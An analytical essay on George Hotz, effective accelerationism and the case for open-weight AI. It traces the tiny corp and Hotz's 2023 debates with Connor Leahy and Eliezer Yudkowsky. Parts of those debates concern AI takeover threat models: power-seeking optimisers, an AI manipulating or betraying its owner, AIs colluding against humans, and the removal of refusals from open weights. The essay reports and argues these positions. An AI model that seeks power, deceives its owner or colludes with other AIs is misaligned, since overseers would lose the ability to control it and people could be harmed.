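# George Hotz, effective accelerationism and the case for open-source AI

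## Hotz, effective accelerationism and open models up to spring 2023

George Hotz is an American programmer and entrepreneur who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone and broke into Sony's PlayStation 3 in his early twenties. He later founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, and the tiny corp, which sells computers for AI. Since 2023 he has argued that as many people as possible should own powerful AI, so that no company or government holds it alone.

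Hotz's position overlaps with effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, above all AI, to develop as fast as possible and with few limits. He calls e/acc defensible but does not belong to it. His position also overlaps with the case for open weights, the published numerical parameters of a trained model, which let anyone with the hardware run and change the model. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in early 2023 made open weights a subject of public dispute, and a few months later Hotz was selling a machine to run LLaMA on.

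### From the iPhone to openpilot

In the summer of 2007 Hotz was seventeen and wanted an iPhone, but Apple's exclusive carrier was AT&T and he used T-Mobile. According to *Machine Politics*, Kushner's (2012) profile for *The New Yorker*, Hotz opened the phone with an eyeglass screwdriver and a guitar pick, soldered a wire to the chip that tied it to one carrier, and held a voltage on the wire to scramble the chip's code. He then wrote a program on his PC that made the phone work on any network. His video of the result drew nearly two million views.

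Hacking the PlayStation 3 took Hotz longer and led to a lawsuit. In January 2010 he got past its hypervisor, the software that controls which programs run, and published the method. Sony responded with an update that disabled OtherOS, the feature he had used to get in, which other owners used to run Linux on the console. About a year later Hotz extracted a master key to the machine and posted instructions, after adding code to stop his hack from running pirated games. Sony sued within days. According to JOLT Digest's *Sony Computer Entm't Am. v. Hotz*, the company alleged violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and two computer-fraud statutes, along with trespass and breach of contract. The two sides settled that spring. In their joint statement, published in PlayStation Blog's *Settlement in George Hotz Case* (2011), Hotz denied wrongdoing and accepted a permanent injunction.

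The injunction bound Hotz, but other people already had the key. They had rushed to his site for the files once news of the suit broke, and David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made copies. Hotz gave some grounds for connecting this episode to his later campaigning when he told Kushner that his generation's struggle was "between control of information and freedom of information". But in the same profile he said that he hacked because he was bored, not because of any ideology.

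Hotz founded comma.ai in 2015. The following April, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led a $3.1 million investment in it (Vator, 2016). The company was about to sell a $999 self-driving kit for ordinary cars when the American road-safety regulator threatened daily fines if it put untested technology on the road. Hotz scrapped the product and gave the technology away, Fortune (2017) reported. On 30 November 2016, comma.ai posted its driving software, openpilot, on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with plans for the hardware. Fortune (2016) judged that the switch had probably sped up Hotz's larger plan. The software now works on more than 300 car models. Regulators have much less control over a device that people build themselves from public plans than over one that a company sells.

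### LLaMA and the release of weights

Much the same is true of an AI model. A trained language model consists of a fairly short, generic program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights hold nearly everything the model has learned and are the expensive part to produce. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets other people send requests over the internet, so it can refuse a request, ban a user, alter the model or switch it off.

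A company that publishes the weights gives all of that up. Anyone who downloads the file can run the model offline, copy it, and train it further on data they choose, possibly to remove its refusals. The company can't reverse the decision, because every download is a complete copy that works without its help. It can withhold the next version or sue people who break the licence, but it can't recall the version it has released. Strictly speaking, open-source AI also includes the code and information needed to rebuild the model from scratch, but Hotz and many others use the phrase for open weights alone.

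OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, but it kept the much larger GPT-3 closed. On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models whose largest member had 65 billion weights. Meta meant to share the models only with researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone put the files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down, which made LLaMA an open model in practice, against the terms of its licence.

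The leak came as prominent people in AI were asking for tighter control. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The pause would not have covered the leaked models, which were weaker than the future systems it targeted. But the signatories also wanted auditing, certification and monitoring, which are much easier to apply when a developer still controls the model, and nobody controlled LLaMA after the first week of March.

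### Effective accelerationism

The founders of e/acc, a movement then less than a year old, were among those who welcomed the leak. One of them, the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos", had announced the movement on Twitter in May 2022. His co-founder, bayeslord, also used a pseudonym. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has close ties to research on AI risk. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon. *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (Adams and Hoffman, 2024) introduces him as a physicist, a quantum researcher and the founder of the AI start-up Extropic.

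The founders described e/acc's origins in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a rough transcript of a live audio conversation with Andreessen, whose Twitter name is pmarca. They had met in online rooms of perhaps five to twenty people at three or four in the morning, bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and given a half-joking name to beliefs they already shared. bayeslord also worried that people who favoured world government and universal surveillance would gain money and political influence, and this worry helped start e/acc. He took the philosopher Nick Bostrom to be recommending both measures in a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which considered whether some future invention might let small groups destroy civilisation. That is a loose reading, since Bostrom claimed only that stabilising such a world would require something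 of the kind.

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the movement's manifesto, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, that July. This list of short notes starts from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter in a flow of energy tends to arrange itself to capture and dissipate more of that energy. Life does this well and copies itself, so evolution follows. Intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation, because it finds patterns that help an organism get resources. The notes describe companies and states as organisms made of organisms, and capitalism, which moves resources towards whichever of these organisms prove useful, as a form of intelligence. The two founders conclude that people should help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

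Another strand of the manifesto concerns control. Jezos and bayeslord borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, on which the average fitness of a population, W, rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness within it:

dW/dt ∝ Var(W)

If that holds for firms and technologies too, a society that wants to improve quickly should let people try many different things at once. Regulation reduces the variance. Regulators also work from simple models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, so on this view they will steer it badly even when they mean well.

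The manifesto's best-known claim follows from the first strand. If what matters is that intelligence grows, intelligence need not stay in human bodies, and beff declares no particular allegiance to "the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Verdon considered himself a post-humanist and expected minds to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord responded to the worry that the machines might be clever but feel nothing by saying that evolution would put such "zombie" intelligences at a disadvantage. They gave no evidence for this important claim.

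The argument from physics is the weak part. Even if the universe does favour whatever burns the most energy, it does not follow that anyone ought to help. A reader made this point in a comment under the manifesto, with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the ground that the universe wills her nutrients back into the ecosystem. Fisher's theorem is about heritable differences in reproductive success, so it applies to companies only by analogy, and a company can be very fit in that sense without doing its customers any good. The case against central planning holds up better because it does not depend on thermodynamics, and a person could accept it without accepting the physics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same case in the 1940s, arguing from the way knowledge is scattered among many people.

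Andreessen seems to have come to the movement that way. According to diyhpl.us, he was unsure whether he counted as a full effective accelerationist, but he called himself an accelerationist without irony. His reasons were economic. He thought that growth had been too slow since the 1970s and that slow growth turns politics into a fight over a fixed pie. Verdon told him he was exactly right. The New Atlantis reports that the movement also caught the attention of Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and that the movement's two founders said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. They objected to using fear as the main guide.

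The manifesto does not call for publishing weights, and a few closed laboratories racing each other at full speed would satisfy much of it. bayeslord and Verdon made the link to open models in the same March 2023 conversation, when Andreessen asked what the LLaMA leak would lead to. bayeslord answered that holding strong models back creates a steep gap between a few powerful systems and everybody else, which greatly rewards anyone who builds such a system for bad ends. If the models spread, he argued, all of society adapts as they improve. His argument works only if defenders adapt about as fast as attackers do, which he took for granted. Verdon argued that millions of people experimenting would find better designs than two hundred researchers in San Francisco, because their attempts would vary more. He added that there was a responsibility to spread the ownership of compute, the processing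 power that trains and runs AI models.

### The tiny corp

Hotz stepped back from running comma.ai in the autumn of 2022 and founded the tiny corp that November. The company was built around tinygrad, software he had begun writing in 2020 to teach himself about neural networks. On 24 May 2023, he announced in *the tiny corp raised 5M* (geohot, 2023) that the company had raised $5M, though the more widely reported figure is $5.1 million. The company's goal was "to commoditize the petaflop". A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and Hotz estimated the human brain's computing power at about 20 petaflops, which then cost roughly $1 million to buy. He feared that large entities would end up with most of the world's compute, and he wanted everyone to own an AI.

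A month later, in Latent Space's podcast interview *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, he said that seeing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, go before Congress had convinced him that he had to do it. Altman had testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May and proposed that a government agency license the most capable models. "What are the odds they nationalize NVIDIA?" Hotz asked, referring to the company whose chips train most AI models. He also feared that government and large organisations, which he regarded as much the same thing, would restrict access to compute, and he wanted to make that structurally impossible. The hearing cannot be the whole explanation, because the company already existed when it took place, eight days before the funding post. More likely, it gave political urgency to a business that Hotz was building anyway. He also had a commercial motive, because he had found it difficult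 to buy chips from Nvidia and Qualcomm.

Hotz also argued for speed. In *the tiny corp*, an undated pitch deck that mentions LLaMA and so dates from February 2023 at the earliest, he wrote "I am an accelerationist" and reasoned that cheaper compute means more compute, which brings the future sooner. The FAQ on the company's website gave the tiny corp's purpose as both to accelerate and to "enable AI for everyone".

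The plan began with software because Hotz thought software protected Nvidia more than silicon did. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, sold a $999 graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 123 teraflops (0.123 petaflops). In his deck, Hotz compared ten of these cards with one Nvidia A100. The ten cards cost slightly less and offered about four times the peak speed and six times the memory, but drew nearly nine times the power. Yet almost nobody used them for AI. When Hotz put two in one machine and ran a program, the system crashed half the time, and AMD's own compiler reached only half the peak speed on a test designed to show it off. His comparison therefore described what he expected the cards to do once somebody had written decent software for them.

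tinygrad was to be that software. A framework of this kind takes a model, described as arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and turns it into instructions for a particular chip. PyTorch, the standard one, had recently cut its basic operations from over 2,000 to about 250, and a chip maker had to make those run well before anyone would buy the chip. tinygrad had 12. It builds everything else out of them, so that multiplying two matrices, for instance, becomes some rearranging, a multiplication and a sum. It also puts off calculating until it needs a result, which lets it merge steps. To work out a × b + c, a naive program writes a × b to memory and then reads it back, whereas tinygrad does the whole thing in one pass. If supporting a new chip takes weeks instead of years, many firms can compete to sell compute, and Hotz hoped for fifty of them. No government could then choke off the supply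 by leaning on one.

The product was the tinybox, a $15,000 computer that plugs into an ordinary American wall socket. Latent Space lists its specification as 144 gigabytes of graphics memory and 738 teraflops, which matches six of the AMD cards. That is just enough memory to hold the largest LLaMA, which at two bytes per weight takes up 65 billion × 2 bytes, or 130 gigabytes. The machine must read all the weights once to produce each new fragment of text, and at 5.76 terabytes per second it could do that at most about 44 times a second, which is faster than most people read. The owner could ask the model any question without a company logging or refusing it.

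The company has made slow progress since then. In *Five years of tinygrad*, Hotz, again writing as geohot (2025), reported that it had six people, about $2 million a year in computer sales and a contract with AMD. Its mission had not changed, and he thought it probably had five more years of work ahead.

Hotz had wanted people to train their own AI as well as run it, but the tinybox was far too slow to train a strong model from scratch. Meta reported using 2,048 A100s for about three weeks to train the largest LLaMA. One tinybox, working as efficiently, would have needed around fifty years. Its owner could run a strong model at home and adapt it to some extent, but someone with a data centre first had to train the model and release its weights.

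## From June 2023: what Hotz says about effective accelerationism

By the summer of 2023, Hotz and the founders of e/acc had much the same goals. They wanted compute to be cheap and widely held, with no licensing regime to take it away. But Hotz kept his distance from the movement. Near the end of his June interview with Latent Space, one of the hosts said that Andreessen was a big supporter of e/acc and that Hotz had been more critical. The host asked Hotz why he said that e/acc's own adherents did not take it seriously.

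Hotz answered that "only the left takes ideology seriously" and that it manages to get energy around its ideas. He took effective altruism as his example, joking that two effective altruists named Sam had asked Congress for regulation and only one of them was in jail. He meant Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, though Bankman-Fried was then on bail awaiting trial and Altman is hardly an effective altruist. Accelerationists, by Hotz's account, had found out some years late that the news was lying to them, and had responded by complaining about it on Twitter. He was describing Andreessen, though he said he liked him.

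Hotz's complaint is fair to many of the followers. *The slow death of the accelerationist* describes people joining by adding "e/acc" to their online profiles, and Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* calls the label an easy way to pass for a deep thinker who does good. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one participant judged that the movement had achieved little concretely but had some influence on Twitter. Although the forum is hostile to e/acc, the same discussion includes the view that most accelerationists are earnest, so Hotz's complaint is more accurate as a charge of idleness than of insincerity.

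It is less fair to the leaders. Verdon founded a hardware company, and Andreessen's firm had invested in Hotz's own comma.ai. Posting may also have been the point of the movement. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Verdon started e/acc as a cultural counterforce to people who distrust growth and technology. A movement trying to change how engineers feel about progress has to do much of its work where engineers talk, which in 2023 was Twitter.

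### The debate with Leahy

Hotz was kinder to e/acc that August, when he debated Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture. He argued that a weaker mind can never keep a stronger one locked up, so nobody should count on controlling a superintelligence. He concluded that there were only two real ways forward. One was Ted Kaczynski's view that technology is bad, so people should destroy it and live in the woods. Kaczynski was a former mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. The other was "something more like effective accelerationism". Hotz considered both philosophically acceptable.

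He then explained what he meant by the second option. He said a single superintelligent AI could be bad, but competition among many of them would lead to something like present-day society with more power all round, provided that enough different people held them. The e/acc manifesto of 2022 does not include this condition. Hotz did not invent this version of e/acc, since bayeslord had argued along these lines when LLaMA leaked, but he did choose the part of e/acc he already believed.

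His choice between two options is also too narrow. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticises the movement for telling people they must "accelerate or die", and Hotz's choice has the same fault. Leahy, sitting opposite him, proposed a pause of a few years to understand the technology better. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has since proposed d/acc, which would selectively speed up defensive and decentralising technologies. Hotz can rule out these alternatives only if his premise holds and no amount of time or selective effort would make a superintelligence controllable.

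Later in the debate, Leahy asked Hotz to imagine that the two of them had built a very powerful AI at home. Was the world more likely to die if federal agents seized it, or if it fell to a fringe of e/acc that openly wants AI to replace humans? Hotz said the government was more likely to kill everyone, while the e/acc people were more likely to kill a large majority. He thought that wiping out the whole species would be very hard and would take malice. He also feared that a world government would keep everybody passive and content, which he considered worse than extinction, whereas most accelerationists would want to build spaceships and leave. He mentioned that he was not e/acc himself and did not use the label on Twitter.

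This is a weak defence of e/acc. Hotz granted that accelerationists are the greater danger to most people now alive, and he avoided Leahy's question about the few who want humans gone by talking about the many who like rockets. Leahy pointed this out, and Hotz did not press the matter.

His remarks in June and August are nonetheless compatible. Hotz agrees that people should keep building AI and spread it widely, but he declines to join the people best known for promoting that policy. In his pitch deck for the tiny corp, he had called himself an accelerationist, without the "effective".

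Hotz's clearest statements about e/acc by name come from the summer of 2023, when Verdon was still anonymous. His other interviews and later essays show how much of its doctrine he shares.

### How much of the doctrine he shares

Hotz agrees with e/acc that AI will keep getting stronger, but his reasoning is much plainer. Verdon and bayeslord argued from thermodynamics that people have a duty to advance the will of the universe. Hotz told Leahy only that computers improve every year while people stay roughly the same, so computers will overtake people, and that nothing short of a catastrophe will reverse the trend. He derived no duty from this. His argument is easier to check than theirs, but the trend depends on people building chips, and it doesn't prove that they can't build fewer. Hotz allowed that politics might change the speed, but he thought people's real influence was over who would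 hold the new power.

Hotz disagrees more deeply with the e/acc founders about intelligence, whose growth they treat as what matters most. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), called intelligence "just the current bottleneck for a few things". He had once read Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI could destroy humanity, and expected a hard takeoff, in which AI improves itself to superintelligence within days or months. Making hardware at comma.ai changed his mind. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after twenty minutes, and a chip takes three months to make however clever its designer is. He was attacking people who expect a takeoff, but his argument also counts against e/acc. If shortages of other things soon limit what each gain in intelligence can achieve, the total amount of intelligence is a poor measure of progress.

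The next day, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype (geohot, 2026)*, Hotz nevertheless described himself as "absolutely giddy" about the new models and was delighted that one running on his own machine could set up his Linux computer for him. He dismissed talk of a closing window or a permanent underclass, and the idea that AI will suddenly take over everything within reach of Earth. He offered to bet everything he had against such a takeover.

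Hotz's view of humanity's future is closer to e/acc than his scorn for it suggests. In the essay on AI 2040, he wrote that "machines, or some hybrid" are probably humanity's successor species in the long run, because space suits them far better than people. Verdon expects something similar. In the Latent Space interview, Hotz said he had wanted to merge with a machine since he was little. He didn't think this would require electrodes. He thought an AI girlfriend would be enough, since couples already become something like one person, and he was serious about building one as the product of a third company. He guessed that the information in his brain might compress to a couple of gigabytes, and he had already put thousands of hours of video of himself on YouTube.

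He told the hosts that his ambition was to live forever in virtual reality with this girlfriend. That is hard to reconcile with his greatest fear, wireheading. In another interview that June, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he named it as the most obvious way the human species might end. The word originally meant stimulating the brain's reward centres directly, and Hotz uses it for people amusing themselves to death in front of an endless TikTok feed. He may think the difference is who runs the machine, since he would own his, but people could still lose themselves in a machine they owned.

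Hotz also takes the dangers of AI more seriously than e/acc's usual tone suggests. The movement's founders support work on alignment but object to being guided by fear. Hotz told Latent Space that there was "a decent chance that AI kills 95% of us", then added that AI would not really be the cause. He thought people misstate the alignment problem by asking whether a computer will obey the company that owns it, when they should ask whether that company, or the government, is on their side. He thought the answer was no, "and that's how you end up dead".

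He did not expect total extinction, and his reasoning was much like that of the e/acc founders. He relied on *The Goddess of Everything Else*, a fable by the blogger Scott Alexander in which creatures made only to kill and multiply learn, stage by stage, to cooperate. Hotz saw the AI that turns the whole world into paperclips, a standard example in writing about AI risk, as a perfect form of cancer, and he thought cancer doesn't win. That is true over the whole history of life, but cancer kills many of the bodies it starts in, and humanity might be in the position of the body. Like the claim by Verdon and bayeslord that evolution will weed out unfeeling machines, this is a hope about how evolution tends to go, with little evidence that it will go that way in time to help anyone now living.

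Hotz and the e/acc founders have similar views on pauses and regulation, but their reasons differ. Hotz told Leahy that a pause would make matters worse, because it would preserve a world full of nuclear weapons and leave governments in control of AI. But he agreed that training could become dangerous at some far larger scale than Leahy had in mind, and he said he would support a legal cap on any one organisation's share of the world's compute. The manifesto objects to regulators because they know too little and reduce variety. Hotz mainly objects to the power that regulation gives to whoever enforces it, so he can accept a rule that breaks power up. The e/acc founders could also accept such a rule on their own principles, since one dominant laboratory reduces variety as much as a regulator does, but in the manifesto they directed that argument at the state.

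Hotz's main concern has remained the concentration of power. In his blog essay *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism* (2026), he argued that companies selling access to closed models use talk of safety to keep their customers dependent, much as lords kept serfs. He also cares about speed, but a race between a few closed laboratories, which the e/acc manifesto leaves room for, would be close to the outcome he dreads.

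This also explains his impatience with posting. Hotz told Latent Space he was grateful that AI was not developing behind closed doors like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, and he promised to fight hard to keep it that way. He admitted he found it somewhat upsetting that part of the tiny corp's purpose was only to prevent something bad, so he was glad that it would also build cheap, powerful computers. A government would find it harder to recall thousands of machines from people's homes than to ignore complaints on Twitter, but the tiny corp's sales are modest, so Hotz, too, is still a long way from presenting a government with that problem.

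### Verdon's "Second Amendment for AI"

Since 2023 Verdon has put more weight on the same concern. In early 2024 he had his own debate with Leahy, *Showdown between e/acc leader and doomer*, and its notes list the dangers of too much legislation and of centralised control among his themes. In his December 2024 interview with Adams and Hoffman he argued for a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the American constitution protects the right to keep and bear arms, and many of its defenders value an armed population as a check on the state. Similarly, a Second Amendment for AI would mean that citizens could own and run powerful models, so that the government never has a monopoly on them.

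That is very close to what Hotz told Leahy he feared, a small group having a superintelligence when he does not. Verdon was already speaking of a responsibility to spread the ownership of compute in March 2023, two months before Hotz announced the tiny corp's funding, so it would be wrong to conclude that Hotz converted the movement. But the emphasis changed. Decentralisation began as a by-product of the manifesto's case for variety, and by the end of 2024 Verdon was presenting it as something like a civil right.

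The comparison with guns weakens Hotz's case because it concedes that AI is a weapon. American law lets citizens own rifles but not nuclear bombs, so the analogy raises again Leahy's question of which of the two a superintelligence resembles more. Hotz's method also differs, because a constitutional right depends on courts and governments to honour it. He does not trust them to do so and relies instead on cheap, plentiful hardware.

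A right to own an AI, if modeled on the Second Amendment, also wouldn't provide anyone with one. That amendment restrains the government but doesn't require manufacturers to sell guns. Similarly, a company that kept its model's weights secret wouldn't violate anyone's rights.

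## August 2023: the argument for open AI in two debates

Hotz wanted everyone to have an AI, whatever the law said about their right to one, and he made his fullest case for this in two online debates in August 2023. His debate with Leahy was released on 4 August, and he debated Yudkowsky on YouTube on 15 August. Both opponents think advanced AI may well kill everyone. Leahy nonetheless accepted so much of Hotz's case that their disagreements are fairly easy to identify.

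### One farmer, many chickens

Hotz began by agreeing with Leahy that intelligence is dangerous. He expected it to keep growing anyway, so he cared most about who would hold it. He pictured a farm where one farmer rules many chickens. The farmer rules because of his intelligence rather than his size, since a cattle farmer rules animals much larger than himself. Hotz argued that if the law restricted open models, or reserved compute for people the authorities trusted, those people would be the farmer and he would be a chicken. He argued that giving everyone an AI would prevent anyone from having that kind of power over others.

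Leahy used the same farm analogy to argue that the owners of AI would be chickens too. He expected that, unless somebody first solved hard technical problems, superintelligences would work with each other or fight each other, and ignore people. Farmers keep chickens for meat and would stop if they found a better source of it. Horses did badly once people no longer needed them for transport.

Hotz had more ordinary uses in mind for a personal AI. He worried about cloned voices, automated calls that waste only the victim's time, and spam that reads as if a person wrote it and gets past Google's filter. He did not trust large organisations to protect him, because they had their own noise to feed him, so he wanted an AI at home that watched out for him. This part of his case is strong. A good spam filter needn't be superintelligent, and people have an obvious reason to prefer one that doesn't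 belong to an advertising company.

### Whose side the machine is on

As he had in June, Hotz treated alignment as a political problem and barely as a technical one. He saw nothing new in an AI whose values differed from people's, because people had always tried to exploit each other. He told Leahy that if you own the computer and run the software, the AI is aligned with you.

Leahy asked whether Hotz, given the largest LLaMA, money and time, could make the model completely immune to jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Hotz said no, but he called that "unexploitability" and kept it strictly separate from alignment. When he wants something from a person, he asks first whether they are willing to do it and then whether they are able to. Similarly, a chess program that loses was trying to win but wasn't good enough. He thought he could build a system that was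 on his side, but he didn't think he could stop a more powerful intelligence from exploiting it.

Leahy rightly called the distinction useful, though he added that it can be hard to tell which of the two has failed. But it weakens the idea of the AI as a bodyguard. If a stronger AI can turn yours against you, yours protects you only while nobody else has one that is much stronger.

Owning an AI doesn't guarantee that it is on your side, either. The owner of a downloaded model can stop a company from changing it, but its training has already shaped how it tends to behave. Near the end of the debate, Leahy asked why an AI that wanted power wouldn't simply manipulate its owner. Hotz agreed that he couldn't stop it if it decided to betray him. He said he would treat it as an equal, let it go free, campaign for its rights and hope for the best. He also doubted that anyone could engineer an AI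 to care about people. By then he was describing an AI with no particular reason to hurt him, which is much weaker protection than one that is on his side.

### How big an advantage upsets the balance

Leahy asked what Hotz would do if the two of them discovered an algorithm for very powerful AI in a basement. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub immediately. If they kept it secret, he argued, federal agents would take it and the worst people would end up with it. He also doubted that any one discovery could be worth a millionfold advantage. He could believe in a tenfold advantage, but thought it would not shift the balance of power much. He said software and hardware had improved at similar speeds, and even a real discovery could take ten years to put into production.

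Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that 1,000 actors have equal capability and one of them becomes k times as capable as before. Its share of the total is then

k / (k + 999)

With a tenfold advantage, one actor among 1,000 holds 10/1,009 of the total, or about 1%. Its share passes half at around a thousandfold and reaches 99.9% at a millionfold. Hotz's case for letting everyone compete therefore depends on his denial of a hard takeoff, because a takeoff would give one actor an advantage of that size.

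Leahy thought that modest advantages could multiply. If an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann ran on a single tinybox, its owner could run a thousand copies, and they could make the program up to ten times more efficient. The combined gain would be up to ten-thousandfold, which in the example gives one actor about 91% of the total. Leahy moved on to the federal raid before Hotz answered.

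The example also favours Hotz's argument by assuming that everyone starts equal. If an organisation with 20% of the world's compute found a secret method that made its computers ten times as effective, it would have 2 units of capability against 0.8 for everybody else, or 71% of the total. If it published the method, its share would fall back to 20%. This is a good argument for publication, but it also shows that a tenfold advantage is harmless only when power is already widely spread.

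Both men would accept some legal limit on compute. Leahy had proposed a temporary ceiling on the total number of operations used to train an AI. Hotz thought a ceiling anywhere near the compute used for GPT-3 or GPT-4 was far too low. He would start to worry when somebody could repeat, in 24 hours, all the computation done by human brains in the history of civilisation. He suggested instead capping each organisation's share of the world's compute, perhaps at 20%. He took the idea from cryptocurrency, where whoever controls 51% of the computing power can tamper with the record of payments.

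These two rules guard against different dangers. A cap on shares stops anyone from getting too far ahead but lets everyone grow, and 20% of a much larger total might be enough to train a system that no one can control. A ceiling on operations limits how powerful any single system gets, but one organisation could still run an enormous number of permitted systems.

Leahy objected that equal compute means little if software is unequal, since the leading laboratories had training secrets that open developers lacked. Hotz suggested that perhaps the law should force the laboratories to publish those secrets. Given the figures above, he would need a rule like that. He would also need an authority that could count the world's chips and make a company or government give some up, even though he deeply distrusts the people who would hold that much power.

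### Malicious users and weapons with no defence

Leahy pointed out that if Hotz published the algorithm, people who want to kill as many others as possible would get it too. Hotz agreed, and said that everybody else would get it as well. He compared it to Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which both men consider a great good even though some of its users are terrorists who may be planning bombings on it. But Hotz had opened the debate by saying that encryption favours the defender, that nuclear bombs favour the attacker, and that AI was unclear. The comparison with Signal supports his case only if AI turns out to favour the defender, as encryption does.

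Leahy then asked whether Hotz would still want to spread power widely if anyone could use kitchen tools to build an unstoppable weapon that would destroy the universe. Hotz said that in such a world we are dead whatever we do, and that this might be why nobody has heard from aliens. Leahy thought people might survive by agreeing not to build the weapon. Hotz accepted that a group small enough for its members to know each other could keep such an agreement. But he thought the whole world could keep it only under an unbelievable degree of tyranny, and he would rather die than live under that.

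Hotz has a point about kitchens, since a government that wanted to prevent that weapon would have to watch all of them. But Leahy chose an extreme case, which made it easier for Hotz to answer him. Most very dangerous technologies need something scarce, such as enriched uranium, and governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world tyranny. Advanced chips are scarce too, and Hotz's own cap depends on someone keeping track of them. When attack has the advantage but the means are hard to get, slowing the spread might give people time to build defences. Hotz's answer doesn't cover such cases. He accepted that humanity will eventually find a doomsday device and that AI will bring the day closer, but he still thought that giving everyone AI would turn out better than a pause.

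### AIs with no use for people

Leahy's deeper worry was that an AI could be dangerous without a malicious user. He argued that an AI with almost any goal will find power useful, just as a chess program will usually trade a pawn for a queen, without being told to collect queens, because a queen can do more. Hotz first attributed the human desire for power to evolution, which AI does not share, but he came to agree that a strong enough optimiser will seek power. He did not think it would get any. "I'm a powerful optimizer" too, he said, but people at every corner tell him no. He thought an AI a hundred times smarter than anything else could take over Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but would fail if an equally capable AI were checking Azure's security.

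That is a reasonable answer to the fear of one AI defeating all the others, but a poor one to Leahy's fear that the AIs will be busy with each other and have no place for humans. Hotz expected AIs to be as inconsistent as people and to pull society in every direction, so they would never all agree to turn everyone into paperclips. Leahy replied that they wouldn't have to agree, because each could do something random that happened not to include humans. Hotz answered that if liberals decided to paperclip people, conservatives would strongly oppose it. This works for political parties because all their members are people, but it works among AIs only if some of the powerful ones care whether humans survive.

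### Does it matter when?

Yudkowsky accepted less of Hotz's case than Leahy had, and much of his debate with Hotz was about timing. Hotz granted that an AI could improve itself and that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. But he did not believe that an AI could go from a server farm to killing everyone with microscopic diamond robots, and he asked for extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky answered that his argument didn't depend on anything so fast, only on a big enough gap between AIs and people, however long it took to develop.

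Hotz thought the speed mattered a great deal. Knowing it would tell people when to shut the machines down, a slower pace would give researchers time to solve alignment, and no politician would treat a danger one year away like one a thousand years away. Yudkowsky thought it was much easier to predict where AI would end up than when, and having seen the people working on alignment, he didn't expect them to finish in time. The forum post *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* agreed with Hotz that timing matters, but accused him of treating an unknown date as if it were many decades off.

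Hotz gave his own figures the next day in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). He put the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops, a zettaflop being a billion trillion calculations per second, and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. This left the machines about 16 doublings behind. He reckoned that their computing power doubled every four years, so they would take 64 years to catch up. He expected the economy to speed up along the way, perhaps until it doubled every two years, and thought that sounded "awesome".

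Even if the figures were right, they would give the date when machines match all of humanity, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that date. People are bad at combining their intelligence. Hotz and Yudkowsky had discussed a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a large crowd of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no group of humans could beat the chess program Stockfish 15, however much they practised. If he is right, even the example of the 1,000 actors is too optimistic, because it assumes that the 999 can combine their strength.

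Hotz also thought physics left little room to improve on the brain. He believed the brain was close to the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Yudkowsky thought the brain was about a million times less efficient than the limit allows. Hotz's own estimate of 20 petaflops per brain is evidence against his view. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would use 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation, roughly 300,000 times the limit for a single bit. One calculation may erase many bits, but it would have to erase hundreds of thousands for the brain to be near the limit.

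Hotz's better argument was that some problems stay hard however clever the solver is. He noted that nobody expects a superintelligence to crack AES, a standard encryption method, and he thought that designing working nanobots at the first attempt might be similarly out of reach. Hotz may be right about nanobots, but Yudkowsky had said that his own argument didn't depend on them.

### Would the machines side with each other?

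Daniel Miessler, who writes about technology and security, complained that debates like this one never isolate a disagreement and then resolve it. Hotz and Yudkowsky at least isolated one, which was whether powerful AIs would side with each other against humans. Yudkowsky compared people to planets, and AIs to moons and suns. The moons might help the planets, but the suns would work together, and no number of planets and moons could outweigh a sun. Hotz asked why the sides would be humans and machines, when humans fight wars against each other. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently intelligent minds would find a way to avoid wasteful fights among themselves.

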